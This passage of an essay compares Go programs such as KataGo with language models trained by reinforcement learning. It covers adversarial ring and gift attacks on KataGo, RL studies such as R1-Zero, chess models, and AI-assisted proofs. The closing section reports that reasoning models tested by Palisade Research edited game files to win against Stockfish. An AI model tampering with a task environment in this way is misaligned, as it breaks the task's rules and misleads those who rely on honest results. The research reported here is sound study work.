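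The transformer also lost to ring attacks. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. A version trained further against the transformer won 78% when the transformer used 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat it by hand at the same setting. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board.

Before this experiment, Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result counts against the narrow version of his explanation, that convolution alone causes the error. Double counting remains possible, because a transformer could also learn to add up liberties without checking for repeats. The transformer was trained with only about 3% as much computing as the June 2022 KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem.

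They considered self-play a likely remaining cause and deep learning in general the other possibility. Self-play is a plausible cause because a network's copy has the same blind spot and is therefore unlikely to exploit it. But in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues found that networks can misjudge rings without any self-play. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other also had some transformer blocks. Each then played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from positions that already contained a ring.

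| Program | Type of network | Learned from | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Mostly convolutional | Self-play | 97% |
| Tseng and colleagues' program | Transformer | Self-play | 78% |
| Ju and colleagues' first network | Convolutional | Human games | 70% |
| Ju and colleagues' second network | Mixed | Human games | 24% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the programs faced different versions of the attack from different starting positions. But both convolutional networks and transformers have the weakness, whether they learn from self-play or from human games.

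The third row is especially relevant to whether programs come to resemble humans. The people in those games could probably have dealt with a ring, but they rarely had to, so the network had few examples to learn from. It learned to imitate their play in ordinary positions without learning how they would judge a ring.

Adding transformer blocks clearly helped, so the type of network matters, but the mixed network still judged rings poorly. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one, while always predicting 0, for undecided, would have given an error of 1. The mixed network also played against only the original adversary. Several versions of KataGo had learned to beat that adversary but then lost to a retrained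 one.

A shortage of ring positions in the training data could explain the misjudgement in all four programs. KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from such positions, and within two months its judgement of many of them had changed dramatically. So small an addition would have made little difference if rings had already been common in the training games.

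A famous Go problem shows the same effect without a ring. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, edited from an interview on the podcast All Things Go, Wu describes a problem from the early 1700s that contains a string of more than a dozen stones with one liberty. The opponent could capture the string immediately, but capturing it too early would lose the wider fight. Such positions are so rare in ordinary games that a normally trained program is "basically hopeless" at the problem. Wu trained a program on this one position for a week, and about halfway through it began to find interesting moves that he hadn't seen in any earlier analysis.

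KataGo handles the broken rings in Wu's tests even though they are presumably rare in its training data too, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why it misjudges complete rings. Most likely, KataGo learned a simple rule from common shapes that also works for unfamiliar groups, unless they close into a ring. It probably saw too few rings in training to correct the rule.

One participant in the discussion suggested that a network unable to recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, KataGo did keep losing to new kinds of ring, but it didn't forget how to beat the old ones.

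Wu said in the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted that people still aren't entirely sure of the cause. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of these newer networks against ring attacks.

### Mistakes that need no ring

Tseng and colleagues also discovered what they call the gift attack. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

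This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search. The mistake is strange because giving away the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the superko rule. KataGo had also trained under superko rules, and its inputs mark the moves those rules forbid. A human player could avoid the trap by connecting the stones.

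In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, Wu wrote that the loss was only two or three moves away, not too far ahead for the network to predict, as one reader had suspected. The network's raw predictions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. The exact rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes often occur in ordinary games where the recapture is legal and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

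If Wu is right, the gift attack, like the ring attack, works because KataGo relies on a shortcut that almost never hurts it in ordinary games. Wu fixed KataGo's weakness to this particular version of the gift attack by adding examples to its training, and the same adversary then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

KataGo can also fail at a task that a person could complete by applying one simple rule every time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a constructed position in which Black wins by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The paper suggests that the length of the task may be the problem, since a single missed reply loses the game. If Black needed 20 such replies and found each one 97.5% of the time, it would lose about 40% of its games.

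### Did the networks learn what a liberty is?

One participant in the discussion counted the ring attack as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which every learner should arrive at the same natural concepts. Liberties are an obvious candidate for such a concept, but KataGo seems to have learned a slightly different one, and the difference was large enough for much weaker players to exploit.

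Wu replied that there are two simple concepts a network could learn here:

- The number of different empty points next to the group.
- A running sum that adds each stone's liberties to those of its neighbours without doubling back, and subtracts something when the group touches the same empty point from several sides.

A mathematician would prefer the first, but the second takes less memory to compute. To make the running sum correct for rings, the network would also have to store every stone and empty point it had already visited. Programmers often make a similar mistake in code that follows connections from one item to the next. If they forget to record which items the code has visited, it may work until it reaches a loop. Wu suspects that KataGo learned something like the running sum, but said he had no direct evidence.

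Another participant thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that training it to resist attacks would bring it closer. The disagreement is partly about how strong the hypothesis is meant to be. In a weaker version, learners keep whatever information is useful in the situations they meet. KataGo is consistent with this, since both ways of counting predict captures almost equally well in ordinary games, but this version allows two learners to share a concept in everyday cases and disagree in unfamiliar ones. In a stronger version, shared concepts also hold up in unfamiliar positions, and KataGo is a counterexample if Wu is right about the running sum.

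KataGo is an imperfect test of what a network discovers by itself, because it receives some liberty counts as inputs. But Wu also tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three independent programs modelled on AlphaZero, and all badly misjudged the rings. The programs may therefore have converged on a shared concept, as the hypothesis predicts, but one that differs from the human one.

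### Do people have similar blind spots?

People may have weaknesses that nobody has been able to find. One participant in the discussion imagined training a chess program against a simulator of the champion Magnus Carlsen, with millions of chances to see how he would reply, but doubted that a win found this way would really count as beating him. Nobody can run that experiment, so KataGo's losses don't show that a human champion would withstand an opponent trained in the same way.

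People also misjudge rings at first. Go players have a rule of thumb for spotting "false" eyes, which won't keep a group alive. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that look false by this rule, but the group is alive because its stones connect around the ring.

Wu said on the podcast that this shape confuses people too, and that networks may use the same rule of thumb. That could explain why a network misjudges a living ring as dead, but KataGo lost to the attacks because it made the opposite error, treating rings in danger of capture as safe. So the false-eye rule can't replace the counting hypothesis, but it suggests that networks can misjudge rings in more than one way.

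People and these networks differ most clearly in how they recover from the mistake. People usually understand rings soon after someone explains them, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against all their ring attacks almost every time.

KataGo needed many examples of rings, and what it learned from them didn't cover every new one. The May 2023 network had trained for 973 million steps with ring positions among its training data, yet it lost nearly half its games to a retrained adversary. Wu explained in the podcast interview that the examples can never cover every case, because rings vary in size, liberties and eyes, and several groups may be fighting at once. Training has corrected the vast majority of KataGo's earlier misjudgements of rings, but a rare combination of these features can still defeat it.

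This comparison favours people in one respect, because nobody can explain a ring to KataGo in words. Wu describes his own play as mostly quick pattern recognition with some calculation on top, so a player may misjudge a ring at first glance much as KataGo's network does. But a player who has heard the explanation can then check that impression by counting the liberties one by one, remembering where the count began. KataGo's search has no equivalent step, since it explores more moves but evaluates each new position with the same network.

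## Experiments on language models trained further by reinforcement learning

Nobody can explain a ring to KataGo, but a language model has already read a vast number of human explanations when its reinforcement learning begins. A well-documented example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives enough detail to compare this training with AlphaGo Zero's three-day run:

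| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A network trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text |
| Attempts | 4.9 million games | 5.3 million answers |
| Options at each step | About 250 legal moves | More than 100,000 tokens |
| Looking ahead | 1,600 visits per move | No tree search |
| What each attempt teaches | A search result for every move, and who won | One score for the whole answer |

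AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero made a similar number of attempts, but AlphaGo Zero learned far more from each. R1-Zero received only one score per answer, and an answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, later twice that. According to the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode on AlphaGo, people surely learn in a way closer to AlphaGo's. If so, AlphaGo Zero learned in a more human-like way than R1-Zero, even though it started from random play and R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text.

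The number of options matters even more. A Go game of 150 moves with 250 choices each allows about 10³⁶⁰ sequences, while an answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that a program starting from scratch in such a space would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem but also limits the search, because most answers that differ greatly from the starting model's are nonsense and earn no reward.

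### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

In early systems, reinforcement learning used little computation compared with pretraining. Training R1-Zero by reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU hours. Pretraining its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. If each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, pretraining would have taken about 2.3 million GPU hours, and reinforcement learning would have added about 4% to that.

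The share of computing spent on reinforcement learning has since grown quickly, which Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, attributes to the very low base it started from. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes this as training at pretraining scale.

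Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) announced a coding model whose post-training used more computing than the pretraining of its base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor said that 85% of the computing was used after the base model, though this figure combines reinforcement learning with other additional training. The leading laboratories don't seem to have published comparable figures for their 2026 models.

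Researchers can therefore no longer safely assume that reinforcement learning is too small a part of training to change a model much. However, most of the controlled experiments used small models and short training runs.

### R1-Zero and the language it reasoned in

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked human solutions at this stage, because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them against the known solution or ran them as code. The reward was for a correct answer, plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

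advantage = (its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose four of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely, including useless or mistaken ones, and every token in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

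R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps.

The program had probably seen many examples of people going back over their own work before it began doing so itself, so it may not have discovered the habit independently. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a substantial amount of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of corner sequences is much better evidence of convergence, because it had no human games to learn from.

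R1-Zero also departed from human habits by sometimes mixing English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning, and its text could be hard to read. The training included a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, but its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift within each 400-step stage but did not keep it close to the original model, which was trained on human text.

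To discourage later models from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. It tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model kept less and less to the human convention of writing in one language as training went on. Adding the language reward kept its language consistent, left its performance in mathematics about the same, and slightly lowered its performance in coding.

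Making the reasoning more conversational may have reduced performance more. For R1, the successor meant for general use, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. That version scored 59.0% on AIME, far below R1-Zero, and DeepSeek attributes the low score to the small number of examples. Further training brought the finished R1 to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also trained R1 for writing, helpfulness and safety, so readable reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

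### New strategies or better selection?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned new methods, or it may just use its existing methods more reliably. To separate the two, researchers compare models with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, then

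pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem with a 2% chance per try has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99%. Here is an invented test with two problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single try, yet it can no longer solve problem B at all. Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a much milder form, across mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems:

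| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a separate test on the 30 AIME problems, a trained model solved 19 and its base model solved 23, including those 19. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

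With many tries, though, a model can also do well on pass@k by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved. They got similar results in coding, where lucky guesses rarely pass all the tests.

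Their checking missed two errors in one of the two base-model answers they print as examples of correct reasoning. The answer adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right.

The loss of coverage may also come from the training method. The experiment in the table used 2,000 training problems, so 450 steps of 128 problems would go through the set about 29 times. R1-Zero trained on each of its problems fewer than twice on average. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the resulting models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on the same test, and all six did on an easier one. The evidence that short training adds few new solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes old ones.

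*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) supports the selection view with a smaller model. It examines 29 school-level problems that the model, when always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries and was right on 23.5% of single tries, so the problems were never far out of reach. Training then continued for another 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure with lenient formatting requirements. The paper considers this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

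Two other papers describe how selection works. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture of both. The model trained on the mixture at first chose between the two at random, so it often picked the wrong one. Reinforcement learning quickly taught it to reason forwards on one kind of problem and backwards on the other. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reweighting existing strategies can broaden or narrow coverage, depending on whether training amplifies or suppresses rare strategies that work.

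The strongest evidence for new strategies comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They pretrained a small network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The network learned to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before this training, even with far more tries. This happened only if pretraining had organised the simple rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress.

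Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 tries, the trained model found valid shortcuts that the original rarely found in 1,024. For example, if the original had a 10% chance of finding a shortcut in 1,024 tries and the trained model had a 50% chance in 16, training would have raised the probability per try from about 0.01% to 4.2%, or roughly 400-fold. The shortcuts also worked with different variables and on a type of circuit for which training had never required them.

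This fits the earlier point that training can build a rare action in stages if each stage is rewarded. It also shows that the dispute depends heavily on what counts as new. The trained model combined steps the original already knew, and a network gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so nothing is strictly new given enough tries. The network trained on human games gave AlphaGo's move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance, so it would have about a 63% chance of picking the move at least once in 10,000 tries. Move 37 would therefore not count as a discovery under a pass@k test with a large enough k, even though AlphaGo added the ability to tell that the move was good.

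*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that training mainly improves selection among existing strategies on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* goes further, stating that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of extra computing at the time of use. But it says there is little data on scaling up such training. On present evidence, reinforcement learning can build new strategies from familiar parts, though short runs on problems the model can already solve mostly select among existing ones.

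### Why training stays close to its starting point

Many answers can earn the same reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that which answers a model learns to give depends partly on where its training examples come from. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means the model learns from answers it has just written. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates answers from another source.

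Suppose a model answers a question correctly in plain English 30% of the time, correctly in a mixture of languages 6% of the time, and correctly in a private notation 0.01% of the time. The rest of its answers are wrong. These are three ways for it to become perfectly accurate:

| What the model does after training | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Drops wrong answers and keeps the old proportions of correct ones | 1.0 |
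| Always uses the mixture of languages | 2.8 |
| Always uses the private notation | 9.2 |

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, on-policy training with a pass-or-fail reward reaches, of all the models that solve the task, the one closest to the starting model, even with no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning can end at any distance from the starting model, depending on the training examples.

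Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions by reinforcement learning and dozens by fine-tuning, all without a KL penalty, and tested them on unrelated tasks. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept their old abilities almost intact, while the fine-tuned ones had lost many of them. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with sharp losses on other tasks.

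The researchers then used a small image classifier to find out why. They trained it to label handwritten digits and accepted any label that was correctly odd or even, so a 4 labelled "2" counted as correct. The KL divergence from the starting model on this new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about an older task, regardless of the training method. For the language models, the figure was 71%. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the classifier as close as possible to the starting model preserved even more of its earlier ability than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that forgetting depends mainly on how far training moves a model from its starting point.

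In another comparison, on the science questions, two methods that learned from the model's own fresh answers stayed close to the starting model, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers, while two that learned from fixed examples drifted further. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently attributed the lower forgetting to on-policy data. It found that fine-tuning on answers the model regenerates at every pass through the data also reduces forgetting substantially, but using only the initial model's answers is not enough.

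Reinforcement learning's bias toward solutions close to the starting model gives a reason to expect language models to keep human habits that the reward ignores. But this bias preserves whatever the starting model does, human-like or not. It also applies only between solutions that earn the same reward, so a strange strategy that scores better can still win. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models.

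If answers that mixed languages were as likely to be correct as those that didn't, the ideal training in the theorem would leave their proportions unchanged, but DeepSeek saw mixing increase. Either mixed reasoning succeeded slightly more often, which would fit the small drop in coding performance when DeepSeek discouraged mixing, or real training differs from the ideal.

### Language models that play chess

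Chess allows a more direct comparison with AlphaZero. General language models now play it respectably. With a high reasoning budget, GPT-5.6-Sol rates about 2,071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 2,201 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The paper introduces QUEEN, a much smaller model that rates 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730 in fast games. It describes earlier attempts to train language models for chess, including *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), as reaching only modest strength.

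QUEEN joins a language model to one of Leela's chess networks. The language model first learned to read the chess network's activations by answering questions about positions. GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions, and the language model studied those that contained no illegal moves or serious mistakes. After that, it went through a loop modelled on AlphaZero's:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
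2. It writes an explanation of the position that follows each move.
3. A second language model combines these into a better explanation of the original position.
4. The conventional engine Stockfish checks the moves, and QUEEN trains on the explanations that pass.

Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697. Like AlphaZero, it learns from the results of a search, but it imitates filtered text instead of learning directly from a reward, and it relies on a strong outside engine. The chess network is also essential. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces, the language model's first moves avoided serious mistakes in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full system at the same early stage.

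QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its play. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas such as forks and pins correctly, compared with 3.30 for Gemini's explanations and 3.61 for its own. The judge may favour its own style, but QUEEN also scored below GPT-5.6-Luna, which QUEEN easily outplays. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that the loop can't teach QUEEN to describe ideas it has never seen described, and that false descriptions can pass from one round to the next.

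A program can therefore play almost like a grandmaster and still explain its moves worse than weaker players do. The researchers didn't report this score for each round, so it is unclear whether the loop damaged the explanations or just failed to improve them. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's network in 54% of positions with at least five good moves, so it doesn't simply copy that network and add an explanation. But this doesn't show that the explanation determines the move.

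*Xiangqi-R1* (2025) comes closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. It trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on Chinese chess, using several kinds of reward. But it also used expert annotations and engine evaluations, so the model's play can't show what strategies it would learn from reward alone.

Bhaskar and colleagues didn't measure how often QUEEN chooses the moves people play. Monroe and colleagues have already measured GPT-3.5's agreement with human moves, and researchers could easily do the same for a language model before, during and after reinforcement learning. If agreement fell as the model got stronger, that would suggest that the reward was pulling it away from human play, especially if agreement fell further than it normally would for an equally strong program.

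### The missing control

DeepMind could train one Go network on human games and another from random weights, then compare them. None of these language-model studies has a comparable model that learned the same open-ended tasks without human text. So nobody can tell whether R1-Zero checks its work because any successful reasoner would learn to, or because it picked up the habit from human text.

The control is hard to run because random output would almost never earn a reward. If a correct answer in the required format takes ten particular tokens in a row, a network choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing them at any given point. With R1-Zero's method, every answer in every group would score zero, and training would never start. Two Go programs playing at random still produce a winner, which gives them a result to learn from.

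The symbol experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is a partial substitute for reinforcement learning from random weights. Their small network was pretrained, but not on human text, and they could change what it learned first. Researchers could similarly pretrain several networks, each on artificial material showing a different method for solving the same problems, then give them all the same reward. If the networks ended up with the same strategy, the task would explain it better than the pretraining would.

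## Observing capable language models: their proofs, shortcuts and written reasoning

Most people outside the AI companies can't run controlled experiments on the strongest language models and can only watch what the models do, as commentators once watched AlphaGo. According to elbalad.news, a Wall Street Journal article in August 2026 described non-human creativity like that of AlphaGo's move 37, played ten years earlier, as now common in AI. Mathematics is a good place to test that description because experts can read a proof line by line and say which of its ideas they already knew.

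### A proof with a "magical step"

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used GPT-5 to help with one of his proofs. The model made a mistake, he explained how he knew it was wrong, and it suggested something better. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson compared these exchanges to working with a graduate student or colleague. He thought AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper yet.

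Fourteen months later, a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The model ran inside a research system that David Turturean had developed at the startup Physical Superintelligence. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives the full proof, which a computer has checked.

The conjecture concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits after looking up bits T times. Its probability of answering yes is then a polynomial p in the bits, with a degree of at most 2T. The influence of bit i measures how much that bit matters:

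influence of bit i = average over all strings x of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if p has low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably from string to string, at least one bit must have sizeable influence on it. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum one on most strings by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value and repeating. Large quantum speed-ups on such questions would then need inputs with some special structure.

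Four computer scientists who received the proof before its release wrote a guide to it for other experts, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). The outline below follows their guide.

1. For each string x, give every bit a weight. For any other string y, the bits where x and y differ must have a total weight of at least the difference between p(x) and p(y). Earlier researchers had shown that a total weight of about d² is enough for a polynomial of degree d.
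2. Turn p into a yes-or-no function by asking whether its value is above some threshold, and rescale the weights to match.
3. Prove that a yes-or-no function has an influential bit if the weights are small for enough strings on both sides.
4. To prove that, give each yes-string another yes-string as its partner, using each one once. Partners should differ in as many places as possible, and there are some places where they have to differ.

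The inequality in the third step is

largest influence ≥ 4 × A₁ × A₀

where A₁ is the average of 1 ÷ (total weight) over all strings, with no-strings counted as zero, and A₀ is the same with yes and no exchanged. If the answer is simply the first bit, that bit needs a weight of 1 and the others need none. Both averages are then 1/2, and the formula gives exactly the right influence, 1.

Human experts had already planned a similar route. In 2023, Lovett and Zhang proposed an inequality that used the weights on one side only and showed that it would imply the conjecture, but the inequality is false. In one counterexample, the bits come in many small groups, and the answer is yes if any group consists entirely of ones. A single small group is enough to prove a yes, so the weights for yes-strings are small, but no single bit has much influence. The new inequality avoids this problem because the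 no-strings here need very large weights.

The strangest idea comes in the fourth step, where the proof adds up all possible ways of assigning partners, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, so that many of them cancel out. Any assignment that remains can be repaired to meet the extra requirements. The natural approach is to find one good assignment and repair it, but some good assignments can't be repaired.

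The three strings 00, 01 and 10 can be assigned to one another as partners in six ways, if a string may be its own partner. A mistake is a position where a string has the same digit as its partner. Three of the six assignments make exactly one mistake in each position. Two of these have a plus sign and one has a minus sign, so one plus remains after the opposite signs cancel.

Blanc and colleagues call this signed sum "the magical step" and say the argument is entirely different from any proof they know of the classic inequality it extends. But the signed sum is a determinant, which students learn about in a first linear algebra course, and it gives a stronger version of a lemma that Reimer published in 2000. Turturean calls the proof elementary and names five earlier works that inspired its steps. Move 37 was similar, since players knew the shoulder hit well but didn't expect it on the fifth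 line.

The proof also gives no direct method for building a suitable assignment. It shows only that one exists, because a certain sum isn't zero. Turturean lists finding such a method as an open question, and Blanc and colleagues know of none.

### How close people were

Turturean posted the 60-page proof on 6 November 2026. Four days later, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder released a much shorter one, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026). They had spent the previous four months on their own approach with help from ChatGPT 5.6 and 6. They had come up with similar ideas but had no equivalent of the inequality in the third step. After seeing it, they proved a special case of it themselves and used that to complete their own argument.

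This is good evidence that the idea is intelligible, because they could use it in a setting of their own. It also roughly indicates how hard the idea was to find. For move 37, a network trained on human games estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. There is no such estimate for a step in a proof, but three specialists with AI assistance looked in the right area for four months and missed this one.

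Mathematicians seem to have explained the proof much faster than Go players explained AlphaGo's early corner invasion, which took about a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the mathematicians' speed. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, the company kept the result private until the Anthropic model was close to release, which gave it time to consult specialists. Blanc and colleagues also used Anthropic's public models while preparing their guide. Aaronson himself considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it.

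According to Turturean's timeline, copies of the model first found Reimer's lemma and related results in the literature, then set out to extend them to fractional weights. They proposed the inequality in the third step early on, but proved it only together with or after the tools it relies on. The first complete proof, on the third day, guaranteed an influence of at least (variance ÷ degree)²², and later work improved the exponent to 11 and then 7.

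A mathematician might well work this way, reading around the problem, guessing the key statement and then looking for lemmas that would prove it. But the model had learned from human mathematics, and Turturean's system used it specifically to search for existing ideas, propose new ones and combine them. So the resemblance is weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone would lead to human methods.

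### Easy to check, hard to explain

People can understand a result completely without knowing how anyone could have thought of it. A clear case is from July 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture concerns functions built from addition and multiplication that turn one list of numbers into another. It held that such a function can always be reversed if a determinant made from its rates of change has the same non-zero value everywhere.

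Alpöge's counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the function passes. Now try three different inputs:

| x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

All three give the same output, so nobody can work back from the output to the input, and the conjecture is false. Anyone can check this with pencil and paper. The mathematician Abhishek Saha could not tell how Alpöge and the model had found the function, according to cc.cz's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek*. He reasoned that trying every possibility would not have worked and suspected that some human insight was involved.

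Mathematicians often care about that missing part. Russell Impagliazzo co-proposed another famous conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it, and Impagliazzo is helping to organise an independent review. He told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he would have preferred a human to disprove it. People who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them there, which he often finds more valuable than the solution. KataGo's developer had a similar difficulty with move 37, which he doubted anyone could usefully put into words.

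The proofs of 2026 are therefore mixed evidence. Specialists could understand the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within days and recognised most of its parts. It is much less clear how the models choose which parts to combine. A finished proof is poor evidence about that because, like proofs by human mathematicians, it leaves out most of the search that led to it.

### Cheating at chess

Language models can also win in ways that AlphaZero could not. In 2025, Palisade Research set several to play chess against Stockfish from a losing position. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, edited the files that recorded the game in a substantial share of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't write out long reasoning before they act, tried similar tricks only after a hint that normal play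 would fail.

AlphaZero could not alter the board, because its search included only legal moves and a separate program kept track of the position. A language model that can type commands on a computer can send a move to Stockfish, but it can also open the file that stores the position and add a queen.

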